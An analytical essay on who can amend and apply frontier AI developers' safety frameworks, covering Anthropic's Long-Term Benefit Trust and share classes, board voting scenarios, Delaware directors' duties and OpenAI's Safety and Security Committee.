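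Anthropic has a looser rule for the protections it describes in its risk reports. It commits to either keep its practices in line with the description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later report. It should also make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. Suppose a report described a system for monitoring AI agents inside the company, and Anthropic scaled the system back a month later. The rule does not specify who must approve this. Since Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, outsiders might wait up to five months to learn of the change, when they could compare the two reports, or might never learn of it if Anthropic did not consider it noteworthy.

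## Consultation and consent: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the only body outside Anthropic's management and board with a formal part in amending the scaling policy. A body in that position could have any of three powers:

- If it has a right to be consulted, it hears a proposal and comments before someone else decides.
- If it has a right to block, it can refuse, and the old rule stays in place.
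- If it has a right to appoint, it chooses the people who decide but doesn't tell them how to vote.

Anthropic's board has to consult the trustees about amendments to the company's safety policy, but the trustees can't block them. The trustees hold a special share that lets them appoint directors. If the board adopted an amendment over their objections, the trustees could respond only by changing who sits on the board, and Anthropic's share structure determines how far they can do that.

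### The Trust's share

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the long-term benefit of humanity alongside stockholders' returns. The company argued in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this was not enough, because the legal form lets directors consider the public interest without making them accountable to the public. Its solution was a special class of stock, Class T, that lets the Trust's trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

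The Trust's share of board seats grew over several years. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, examined the company's charter when the plan was for the Trust to elect three of five directors. A reader who quoted the charter in a comment said the last stage would come by the earlier of two dates: May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion. Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees became a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

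The trustees choose their own successors "in consultation with Anthropic", according to the company. The trustees decide and the company only comments, which is the reverse of their roles in the amendment clause.

### Who elects the board

Anthropic made the prospectus for its planned stock market listing public on October 26, 2026. It divides the company's stock into five classes, which NDTV Profit, in *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, and Financial Express, in *Anthropic IPO*, describe:

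| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board; generally no other votes |
| F | Seven co-founders, through Founder LLC | 50.1% on general stockholder matters, including the election of the other directors |
| A | Public investors, among others | The remaining 49.9% on those matters |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only |
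| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None on general matters, unless the law requires it |

Each founder in Founder LLC has one vote on how to use the Class F share. Any four of the seven can therefore direct the full 50.1%, as Protos points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Those four can choose every director the Trust does not elect, even if all other stockholders vote the other way.

The amendment clause gives stockholders no vote on the scaling policy, so the founders' 50.1% voting share affects amendments only through the directors it elects. Investors who dislike an amendment could still submit a proposal asking the board to reverse it. The founders could defeat it because, according to the news site KSL, their share also counts on stockholder proposals generally.

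The board has seven seats, and press accounts differ on how many the Trust controls. In September, The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* counted four. It assigned the other three to chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president and board chair, and a director whom Anthropic had not yet named. In November, La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reported that the Trust elects three directors directly and nominates a seventh, but that nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* also describes one of the Trust's seats as "trickier" than the others. The Straits Times seems to have included this seat in its count without mentioning the condition.

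Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have an independent nominating committee. It exempts "controlled companies", and KSL reports that Anthropic qualifies as one because of the Trust's power over the board. Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder, on the committee, where she can help decide whether the Trust's seventh choice of director can take office.

### A vote on a weaker policy

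Suppose the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose an amendment that weakens a safeguard. If the board decides by simple majority and every sitting director votes, the amendment needs four votes on a full board, and a tie defeats it.

| Three directors elected by the Trust alone | Three directors elected by stockholders | Seventh director | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against | 3 for | For | Passes, 4–3 |
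| 3 against | 3 for | Against | Fails, 3–4 |
| 3 against | 3 for | Seat empty | Fails, 3–3 |
| 2 against, 1 for | 3 for | Against | Passes, 4–3 |
| 3 against | 2 for, 1 against | For | Fails, 3–4 |

Neither group of three can pass the amendment alone, and on a full board neither can block it alone. If both groups vote as blocs, the seventh director decides. The stockholders' directors are more likely to support the amendment, since one of them is the chief executive who proposed it. They would need one more vote, either from the seventh director or from a director the Trust elected.

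If the committee rejected the Trust's nominee and the seventh seat stayed empty, the policy would be harder to weaken, because the three directors the Trust elects on its own could defeat the change with a tie. A tie would also block any attempt to tighten the policy. The committee's control over removal matters more than its power to reject a nominee, because the trustees would need its agreement to remove a seventh director who began voting with management.

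The trustees have the most influence between the consultation and the vote. If they learn that one of their three directors supports the amendment, they can replace that director with someone who opposes it. But the amendment clause sets no minimum time between consulting the Trust and voting, so the board could vote before the trustees find a replacement. By contrast, according to AI Lab Watch's post, Anthropic's pre-listing charter required the company to give the Trust five calendar days to intervene before a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half the voting power.

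The trustees' position is much worse after the vote. If the amendment passed 4–3 with all three of their directors opposed, replacing those directors would not help them. To restore the old text, they would need four votes and, as the clause is worded, a proposal from the same two officers who wanted the change. The trustees also cannot dismiss the chief executive. A board majority presumably could, but that would also take four votes.

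Directors owe their legal duties to the company and its stockholders, not to the trustees. A director elected by the Trust may conclude in good faith that a safeguard is too burdensome for the protection it gives. These counts leave out that possibility because they rest on the assumption that directors follow the wishes of whoever elected them.

### How the Trust could lose its powers

A check on the board is weaker if the people it checks can remove it. In 2023 there were three ways to amend the Trust, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance:

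- The trustees and the stockholders could agree to a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree to one, until the trustees gained the power to elect a board majority.
- A supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

The third was a failsafe for investors in case the trustees misused their position. The required supermajority would increase over time, so that the Trust would become harder to alter as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

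Critics saw this failsafe as the Trust's main weakness. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that a body whose powers stockholders can override may not restrain the company when stockholders care most. Whether the Trust can do so depends partly on the size of the supermajority and on who owns the stock. If a few friendly investors could supply the votes, the threat of using the failsafe might alone keep the trustees quiet.

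AI Lab Watch's later post on the charter answered some of these worries. The charter also required at least 75% of the board to approve changes to its provisions on the Trust, which would protect the Trust once it had elected three of five directors. If the listed company keeps that rule, six of its seven directors would have to approve a change, so any two could block it. The author called the lack of bad terms "a small positive update" but was unsure how two of the charter's articles fit together. The author thought most of the remaining risk lay in the Trust Agreement, which was still unpublished. Under that agreement, Anthropic and some groups of long-term stockholders can "enforce" the Trust. An independent person told the author that this was ordinary Delaware practice and would matter only if the trustees broke their own rules, but the author had not verified this.

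The prospectus seems to have changed whose support an override needs. Mowshowitz writes that the founders can overrule the Trust if employees join them. He says Class E shares give employees votes on special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. If these include votes on the Trust's powers, how secure the Trust is depends on whether employees who pledged stock would side with the trustees or the founders in a dispute. These employees may care more about safety than outside investors do, but they also work for the founders.

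The founders' power is meant to end eventually. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), the Class F share begins to expire when two or fewer of the co-founders or their successors remain, and the transition takes about three years. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company after that. Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share going away or being obtained by someone with no commitment to its mission. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Those provisions alone would not preserve any particular safeguard in the scaling policy, or an independent body for the board to consult about that policy.

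### The approval of version 3.0

The most important test of this arrangement so far is version 3.0 of the scaling policy, from February 2026, which removed language that many readers had taken as a promise to pause. Anthropic's amendment clause has called for board approval and consultation with the Trust since 2023, so presumably the board approved this version after consulting the trustees. Anthropic does not record in its changelog who approved it, how the directors voted or what the trustees advised.

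The trustees may have accepted Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally. They may have objected and lost, or won concessions in a draft that the public never saw. Outsiders cannot tell from the changelog which of these happened. Under a consent rule, adoption of the new version would have shown that the trustees agreed to it, and they would have shared responsibility for the decision.

If the board voted on version 3.0 before Narasimhan joined, the Trust's appointees were not yet a majority, and the Trust's power to appoint directors was weaker than it is now. A vote on a similar rewrite today would be a better test of the arrangement.

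Five weeks after version 3.0, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, even if the policy does not require one. The trustees could therefore advise the board to pause, but they could no longer cite the policy's opening commitment as a rule that required it to.

### The powers added by version 3.2

Anthropic gave the Trust a larger role in April 2026. Under version 3.2, the trustees may ask for an external review of a risk report, and Anthropic must get their approval for its choice of reviewers and brief them regularly. The briefings could make consultation on amendments more useful, because trustees who already know a model's test results are better able to question a proposal to change its safeguards.

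The trustees must approve the reviewer, so they could veto a candidate with close ties to Anthropic's management, and Anthropic would have to find someone else. This protects the independence of a review that might embarrass the company.

A risk report applies the scaling policy as it stands, so a review of the report does not decide what the policy should require. For example, if the board raised a threshold in May so that a new model no longer crossed it, an outside reviewer of Anthropic's July risk report could find every test sound and agree that the model falls below the new threshold. The reviewer might add that the old threshold was better, and the trustees could take that criticism to the board, but the new threshold would stay in force unless the directors changed it.

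The review powers are also less secure than the power to appoint directors. The board can remove the review powers by amending the policy, while the power to appoint directors comes from the Class T share's voting rights, which are part of Anthropic's corporate structure.

### Whether appointing directors makes consultation effective

The best argument for the current arrangement is that directors will take advice seriously when it comes from people who can replace them. A director chosen by the Trust has a reason to find out what the trustees think before voting to weaken a safeguard, and management has a reason to avoid proposals likely to split the board. The trustees might then prevent a bad amendment without voting on it or removing anyone. Anthropic describes the Trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI".

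The arrangement also spares the trustees from ruling on every change. Anthropic has amended its policy often in 2026, sometimes mainly to clarify its wording. If each amendment had needed the trustees' consent, a slow decision could have delayed a useful fix. Instead, they can choose directors whose judgment they trust and concentrate on the few amendments that matter.

However, removing a director is a drastic way to influence one vote. Directors also oversee Anthropic's finances, strategy and senior appointments, and the trustees may not want to lose a good one over a single threshold. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told La Nación that the trustees cannot control directors' everyday decisions and, if they disagree with them, "may not be able to remove a majority". The threat of removal is therefore most believable when an amendment is large enough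 to justify a public fight. It does much less to stop a series of changes that are each too minor to justify removing a director but together weaken the policy a great deal.

Early critics also doubted that the Trust would use its powers. AI Lab Watch's post noted that two trustees had left, one in December and one in April, and that the Trust had replaced neither. It had also left a board seat unfilled. A commenter on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that Anthropic had been unclear about when the Trust would appoint a promised director, though the same discussion also attributed some of the timing to coincidence. These complaints are much weaker now that the Trust has five trustees and its appointees are a majority of the board, but they still show that the Trust's formal powers were of little use while positions stayed empty.

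Mowshowitz objects separately that the Trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and the other trustees include former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and national security expert Richard Fontaine. They seem well qualified to notice when management is avoiding a question or a director has a conflict of interest. They would probably need technical advice from someone else to judge whether a new threshold for automated AI research is too high, and the amendment clause does not give them a right to independent advice before the board votes.

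Anthropic could answer that the trustees provide independence and can get technical knowledge from experts on its staff and among its outside reviewers. That is plausible when the company and its trustees broadly agree. The Los Angeles Times considers it unclear what would happen if the trustees decided the founders were no longer devoted to safety and the Trust's board majority tried to intervene. In such a dispute, the trustees would depend on management for much of their information, and any change to the seventh seat would depend on a committee that includes one of the founders.

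## Board approval and the duties of directors

Anthropic's directors approve a new version of the scaling policy by resolution, as they would a budget. Under Delaware law, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI, the directors can reverse that resolution at their next meeting, or sooner if they all agree in writing. Unless the company's charter or bylaws require more, a majority of the directors makes a quorum and a majority of those present decides. On a board of seven, three votes at a meeting of four could change the policy.

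The resolution binds the company's officers but not the board. An executive who released a model without a required safeguard would be disobeying the board, which could dismiss them. The board, however, could waive the safeguard for a single release or amend the policy without first consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Either decision would probably be valid under company law, because the promise to consult is in a policy that the board adopted. It might still breach California's SB 53, which requires a developer to comply with its published framework, if the scaling policy counts as such a framework.

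Board approval also creates a record of what the directors knew. Stockholders with a proper purpose can inspect minutes and other formal board papers, and lawyers often use them to prepare lawsuits. If OpenAI's chief executive amends the Preparedness Framework without board approval, there may be no such papers.

### The business judgment rule

Directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its stockholders. A stockholder who thinks directors have breached those duties usually has to sue on the company's behalf (a derivative suit), and any damages go to the company.

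Two procedural rules stop many of these suits early. The stockholder must have owned stock when the directors made the decision, so someone who first bought Anthropic shares in the November 2026 listing could not bring a derivative suit over version 3.0, which dates from February. The stockholder must also either ask the board to bring the claim itself or show that asking would be futile because at least half the directors (four on a board of seven) could not judge the request impartially.

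If the case goes ahead, the court applies the business judgment rule and presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company. A plaintiff can rebut this by showing that a majority had a conflict of interest or that the board was grossly negligent in gathering information. If the plaintiff can't, the court upholds the decision unless it was irrational, however badly it turned out.

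Directors rarely have to pay damages, even for gross negligence. Delaware law lets a company's charter exempt them from damages for carelessness, and most large companies' charters do. The exemption can't cover disloyalty or bad faith, so plaintiffs try to show that the directors knowingly neglected their duties.

### The duty of oversight

The main case on that kind of neglect is *Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a health care company, paid about $250 million after employees made illegal payments to doctors who referred patients. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them information about legal compliance. He also called the claim that directors failed in this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win.

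The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and described two ways to breach it:

- The directors utterly fail to set up any system of reporting or controls.
- They have a system but consciously fail to monitor it, for instance by ignoring red flags that it brings to their attention.

Both require bad faith. A weak reporting system, or a poor response to a warning, is not enough.

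For two decades courts dismissed most claims that directors had failed to oversee their companies. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made such claims about safety more credible. Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream, and in 2015 a listeria outbreak in its products killed three people. According to the complaint, managers had received reports of contamination for years, but the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report such problems. The company pointed out that it had safety manuals and that regulators inspected its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because these did not amount to board oversight of a "mission critical" risk.

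Two years later, the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss it. The court also found it plausible that the directors had ignored a red flag by treating the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. It allowed the claims against the directors to proceed on both grounds. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, and the Blue Bell case settled for $60 million. Neither case reached trial, so both rulings rest on allegations that the courts had to assume were true.

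Preventing catastrophic misuse seems at least as central to a frontier AI developer as food safety was to the ice cream maker Blue Bell. But the *Caremark* cases concern whether directors receive safety information and respond to it, and they don't set a minimum level of safety. A board could weaken every safeguard in its framework and still satisfy *Caremark* if it continued to receive and discuss risk reports. Amending the framework so that the board no longer received those reports would be legally riskier.

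It also matters whether the danger involves breaking the law. Blue Bell and Boeing worked under detailed safety regulations. SolarWinds, a software company, had no comparable cybersecurity rules to follow when hackers used its product to reach its customers. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim against SolarWinds' directors in 2022, although the committee responsible had not reported to the full board on cybersecurity for more than two years. The judge doubted that *Caremark* covered such a business risk when the company had not broken the law.

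SB 53 brings AI developers somewhat closer to Blue Bell's position. If staff tell the board that the company is not following its published framework, they are now reporting a possible violation of law. A board that ignores such a report takes a real risk, though SB 53 also lets the board respond by amending the framework.

Legal scholars disagree about how far the duty should extend. Roy Shapira argued in *A New Caremark Era* (2021) that *Marchand*, together with stockholders' growing use of internal documents, had made these suits a more serious threat to directors. Stephen Bainbridge, in *Don't Compound the Caremark Mistake by Extending It to ESG Oversight* (2022), wanted to confine the duty to legal compliance and leave other risks to business judgment. He was writing about environmental and social issues, but his argument would also exclude from the duty most of what AI developers promise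 beyond their legal obligations. Courts would struggle to say whether a threshold for automated AI research is too high, but they are better placed to judge whether anyone told the directors that a model was approaching it.

### The duty to balance

Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Delaware's statute makes it hard to use this duty to challenge a weaker safety policy.

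When a decision involves this balance, directors satisfy their duties if they are informed and disinterested and the decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning company stock doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest. The statute also states that directors owe no duty to members of the public because of their interest in the public benefit, so someone injured by a model can't sue the directors for striking the wrong balance.

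Only stockholders can sue, and they must hold a minimum stake, individually or together. The minimum is 2% of outstanding shares in an unlisted company, and the lesser of 2% or $2 million worth of shares in a listed one. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) gives an offer price of $83 a share and a market value of about $2 trillion. At that price and valuation, 2% would cost $40 billion, while $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. Because Anthropic is now listed, any pension fund and many wealthy individuals can afford the stake needed to sue.

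Such a lawsuit may be hard to win. According to an automated summary of *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, an Obsolete article, no Delaware public benefit corporation has been held liable for failing to serve its mission. A successful plaintiff would be more likely to get an order against the company than money because, unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance the required interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty when a court decides whether directors are exempt from damages.

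The balancing duty is more useful as a defense for cautious directors. Anthropic warns in its listing documents that its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", The Straits Times reported. After that warning, an investor would find it hard to challenge a costly safeguard. But the discretion that the duty gives directors also protects a board that drops the safeguard. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Delaware law would then allow the board to decide either way.

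### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, but its directors have a stricter duty on safety matters. This arrangement came from the October 2025 restructuring, which put OpenAI's business in a new corporation controlled by its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan and agreed not to object in return for commitments.

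Under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the corporation's charter requires its directors, on safety and security issues, to consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. On these issues, they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, considers this the most important concession.

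OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, before the restructuring. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was initially one of its leaders, according to OpenAI (2024), and the committee could only make recommendations. Four months later it became an independent oversight committee without Altman, chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and gained the authority, "along with the full board", to delay a model's release.

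The 2025 undertakings keep the committee in the nonprofit and describe broader powers for it. It can require safeguards, and it can halt even a release that OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit. So if the chief executive removed a safeguard from the Preparedness Framework, the committee could still require it for each new model, but it would need to know about the model and be willing to intervene each time.

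OpenAI also agreed to a contract between the nonprofit and the corporation that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions relating to safety and security. Amending the Preparedness Framework seems to be such an action, so amendments may need the committee's approval as well as the chief executive's.

OpenAI's earlier *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) supports that reading. It said the company would create an integrated safety framework "approved by the Safety and Security Committee". But the memorandum describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, when the Preparedness Framework did not require the committee to approve amendments. In May 2026, OpenAI still wrote that it would present material updates to its Frontier Governance Framework to the committee "for oversight". Not For Private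 Gain notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained what "safety and security" covers. It calls on OpenAI to publish the relevant contract wording, which would probably settle the question.

The committee has used at least some of its authority. Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter's testimony in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. This weakens an objection from Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter also testified that the committee had met no resistance. That could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked management to give up much.

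The committee's independence and access to information are still doubtful. Kolter does not sit on the corporation's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the safety information its directors get. As of September, every other Foundation director sat on both boards. The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher with experience in the US government, to its own board and the committee. At the corporation, he is only a non-voting observer. His appointment appears to meet a promise to have a second director who serves only the nonprofit.

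Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members have dedicated staff, or that anyone told them about the containment failures that preceded the Hugging Face attack. One remedy, which Jonas Schuett proposed in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), is a team independent of senior management that checks the company's risk controls and reports directly to the board. He acknowledged that executives could capture such a team. It would still give directors a second source of information when management says a safeguard is no longer necessary.

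### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, according to The Standard. The scaling policy's amendment clause assigns approval to the board and does not mention the committee. Delaware law generally allows a board to delegate such decisions, so the directors might be able to let the committee approve amendments, although that would fit poorly with the clause's wording. More likely, the committee examines proposals before the full board votes.

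The committee should help Anthropic's directors defend against a claim like the one in *Marchand*, provided that it meets and receives useful reports. OpenAI's nonprofit must notify California before making material changes to its own committee's authority. Anthropic's board can presumably reorganize or abolish its committee without notifying any public official first, because Anthropic was never a charity and did not need an attorney general's clearance to restructure one.

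### Removing a safeguard after a warning

Suppose a listed public benefit corporation promises that once a model can automate most AI research, the company will protect it against state-backed hackers. Safety staff warn the board in writing that a model in training is a few weeks from that threshold. Management replies that the protections would cost $3 billion and delay the release by six months. The directors discuss the warning for two hours, vote five to two to delete the requirement, and promptly publish the new text with their reasons. Three months later, hackers steal the model and the company loses billions.

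| Claim | Who could bring it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The board made a careless decision | A stockholder, on the company's behalf | Fails, because the directors read the warning and discussed it |
| The board had no reporting system | The same | Fails, because the warning reached the board |
| The board ignored a red flag | The same | Probably fails, because the directors considered the warning and gave reasons for their decision |
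| The board did not balance the required interests | Stockholders with the minimum holding | Probably fails, unless the decision was irrational or a majority had a conflict |
| The company broke SB 53 | California's Attorney General | Fails if the company followed the old text until the change and its published reasons were not misleading |

The staff's warning helps the directors more than it hurts them, because it shows that the reporting system worked and that the board made an informed choice. If management had hidden the warning, the directors could instead argue that they did not know about it. Stockholders could then sue the executives who hid it, because the Court of Chancery held in a 2023 case about McDonald's that officers also have oversight duties.

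The claim about red flags would be much stronger if the minutes contained no discussion of the warning, or if staff reported intrusions after the vote and the directors did nothing. It would be stronger still if the directors knew that the published reasons were false. Delaware law doesn't protect directors who knowingly cause a company to break the law, even if they expect this to be profitable. All of these claims depend on dishonesty or inaction, so a board that openly decides to take a bad risk is in a better legal position than one that takes it without ever making a decision.

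Before the theft, a stockholder could ask a court to block the amendment, but would face the same presumptions and would have to learn of the vote in time. People harmed by the stolen model would need a different claim, such as negligence. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is already suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the developers knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm.

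The same minutes would be more damaging at OpenAI. A typical public benefit corporation can weigh the $3 billion against the risk, but OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider stockholders' financial interests when they decide a safety issue. Minutes that recorded the cost to stockholders as a reason for the vote would be evidence of a breach. The OpenAI Foundation could sue as a stockholder, because its stake, which Not For Private Gain values at close to $200 billion, is far above the 2% minimum for an unlisted company. It probably wouldn't sue, because the two boards share so many directors.

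The attorneys general are more plausible plaintiffs. California can take disputes under its memorandum with OpenAI to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the state's written consent. Delaware's Attorney General represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

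Neither state is certain to hear about an amendment beforehand. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new mission for the corporation, a reduction in the nonprofit's rights or a move of headquarters out of the state. Changes to the Preparedness Framework don't require this notice, though officials could ask about them at their quarterly meetings with senior staff. The directors could also defend the vote without mentioning stockholders. They could argue that a six-month delay would let a less careful company take the lead, which would be worse for humanity, and a court would have difficulty proving them wrong.

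## When the same people write, amend, interpret and apply the policy

Directors and trustees deal with a safety framework mainly when its text changes. Between amendments, company officers decide what the text means and whether a particular model meets it. Together, these people have four jobs:

- Drafting is writing the words of a rule.
- Amending is deciding to adopt new words.
- Interpreting is deciding what unclear words mean.
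- Applying is deciding whether a model crosses a threshold and what the company will do about it.

| Role | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes | No proposer named; the Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models behind the thresholds |
| Amending | Board | Chief executive or a designee |
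| Interpreting | Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group, when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model |
| Applying | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group assesses and recommends; chief executive or a designee decides |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer takes part in every stage except the vote on amendments. The officer proposes updates, makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", approves development and deployment decisions, checks major contracts against the policy and oversees the resources for carrying it out. The officer and the chief executive make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually hear about the decision afterwards.

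OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has almost as many jobs but less authority. It judges whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, and it reviews changes to the framework. It may also propose updates to the separate Frontier Governance Framework. But OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, so the chief executive or a designee decides both how to amend the framework and how to apply it. The board can reverse those decisions.

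### How an officer could avoid a threshold

A threshold usually burdens the developer only when a model crosses it, so whoever applies the threshold has the strongest reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it when the rule matters most. An officer who could only apply the rule would have to justify that conclusion under wording someone else wrote. An officer who also interprets the rule can choose a reading that supports the conclusion, and one who can propose amendments can ask for new wording if no reading does.

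Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how this could work. One way to meet it is for AI capabilities to advance twice as fast as before, with automation plausibly a large part of the reason. In a footnote, Anthropic imagines a baseline year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would mean making two years of such progress in one, a gain of about 81-fold (9 × 9).

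Suppose staff estimate last year's gain at somewhere between 50-fold and 100-fold, and a new model is waiting for release. An officer who wants to avoid the threshold has three options:

1. **Declare it uncrossed.** Much of the range is below 81, and the officer could find the lower estimates more credible.
2. **Reinterpret it.** The policy also compares progress with the fastest "extended" rate that Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to research. The officer could choose an earlier period with a 12-fold annual gain as the baseline. The threshold would then be 144-fold, which is above the whole range.
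3. **Propose a new one.** The officer and the chief executive could ask the board to require triple the baseline rate, or 729-fold.

Only the third option requires a board vote and a new version of the policy. For the other two, the officer needs at most the chief executive's agreement. Anthropic would have to discuss in its next risk report whether it had crossed the threshold, but readers might never learn that a different baseline would have led to the opposite conclusion.

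The officer could do any of this in good faith. All three readings of the evidence are arguable, and someone who has spent months preparing a release may find the convenient one more persuasive.

The finding also affects whether outsiders review the risk report. Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted report if the company has concluded that a model the report covers crosses this threshold. If the officer and the chief executive conclude that the model doesn't cross it, this requirement doesn't apply, although the Trust can still request a review.

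Anthropic amended this threshold publicly twice, in April and July 2026, when it might have tried to settle the questions privately. In the April changelog, it said the revision included "some substantive changes" to better reflect its "underlying intent". People who drafted a rule are more reliable about what they meant by it than they are at deciding a case under it.

### Interpretations in place of amendments

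In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic reported that it had not used the placeholder tasks its first policy specified for testing whether a model could act autonomously. It used different tasks, although the policy could be read as requiring an update first, and changes to the policy needed board approval. Anthropic believed the new tests were a stronger measure of the policy's benchmark, "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours". That may well be right, but it doesn't settle whether the switch needed the board's approval.

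In the same review, Anthropic disclosed three other shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late, had run other tests without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and had not designed the tests in one area to establish a required sixfold safety buffer. It judged all four shortfalls to pose minimal risk. In the new policy, it stopped specifying tests in advance, doubled the interval between assessments and replaced the buffer with a more general requirement.

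In three of the four cases, Anthropic fell short of a rule and then loosened it. It had a reasonable explanation each time, and it volunteered the information. But the company itself decided whether each shortfall was a sign of a bad rule or poor compliance.

A harder case arose in February 2026, when Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, the threshold in version 2 of the policy for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Two weeks later it adopted version 3.0. The current version has no threshold for entry-level research, only one for replacing or dramatically accelerating whole research teams.

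The officers who had to decide a close case under the old policy also had the power to propose its replacement. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic rewrote the policy to avoid the old threshold, and the company responded cautiously to the doubt by publishing the sabotage report.

OpenAI's framework leaves a similar question open for models at the Critical level. OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has "specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. It doesn't say where it must specify these safeguards and controls, or who decides whether they are good enough. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber with a Critical rating in November 2026 without publishing a new version of the framework. Presumably it concluded it had met the condition some other way, for instance in an internal document. An amendment would have put the new standard in the framework,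 where outsiders could compare it with the old one.

### Who has held the posts

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Officer was Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who also became its chief technology officer. In October 2024 Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, succeeded him. Both men knew the models very well, but they also had senior jobs developing them and, as co-founders, a personal interest in the company's success.

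OpenAI has changed the head of its Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, more often. Aleksander Mądry led the team until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him and later left the post. Dylan Scandinaro came from Anthropic in February 2026 to lead the team, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

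In August 2026 many outlets reported, based on a Financial Times story, that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team. The Financial Times said this had happened at the end of July and that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the team still existed and that its research leaders reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Engadget corrected its story and apologized in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), saying it understood that the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report and that nobody disputed the division of work by subject.

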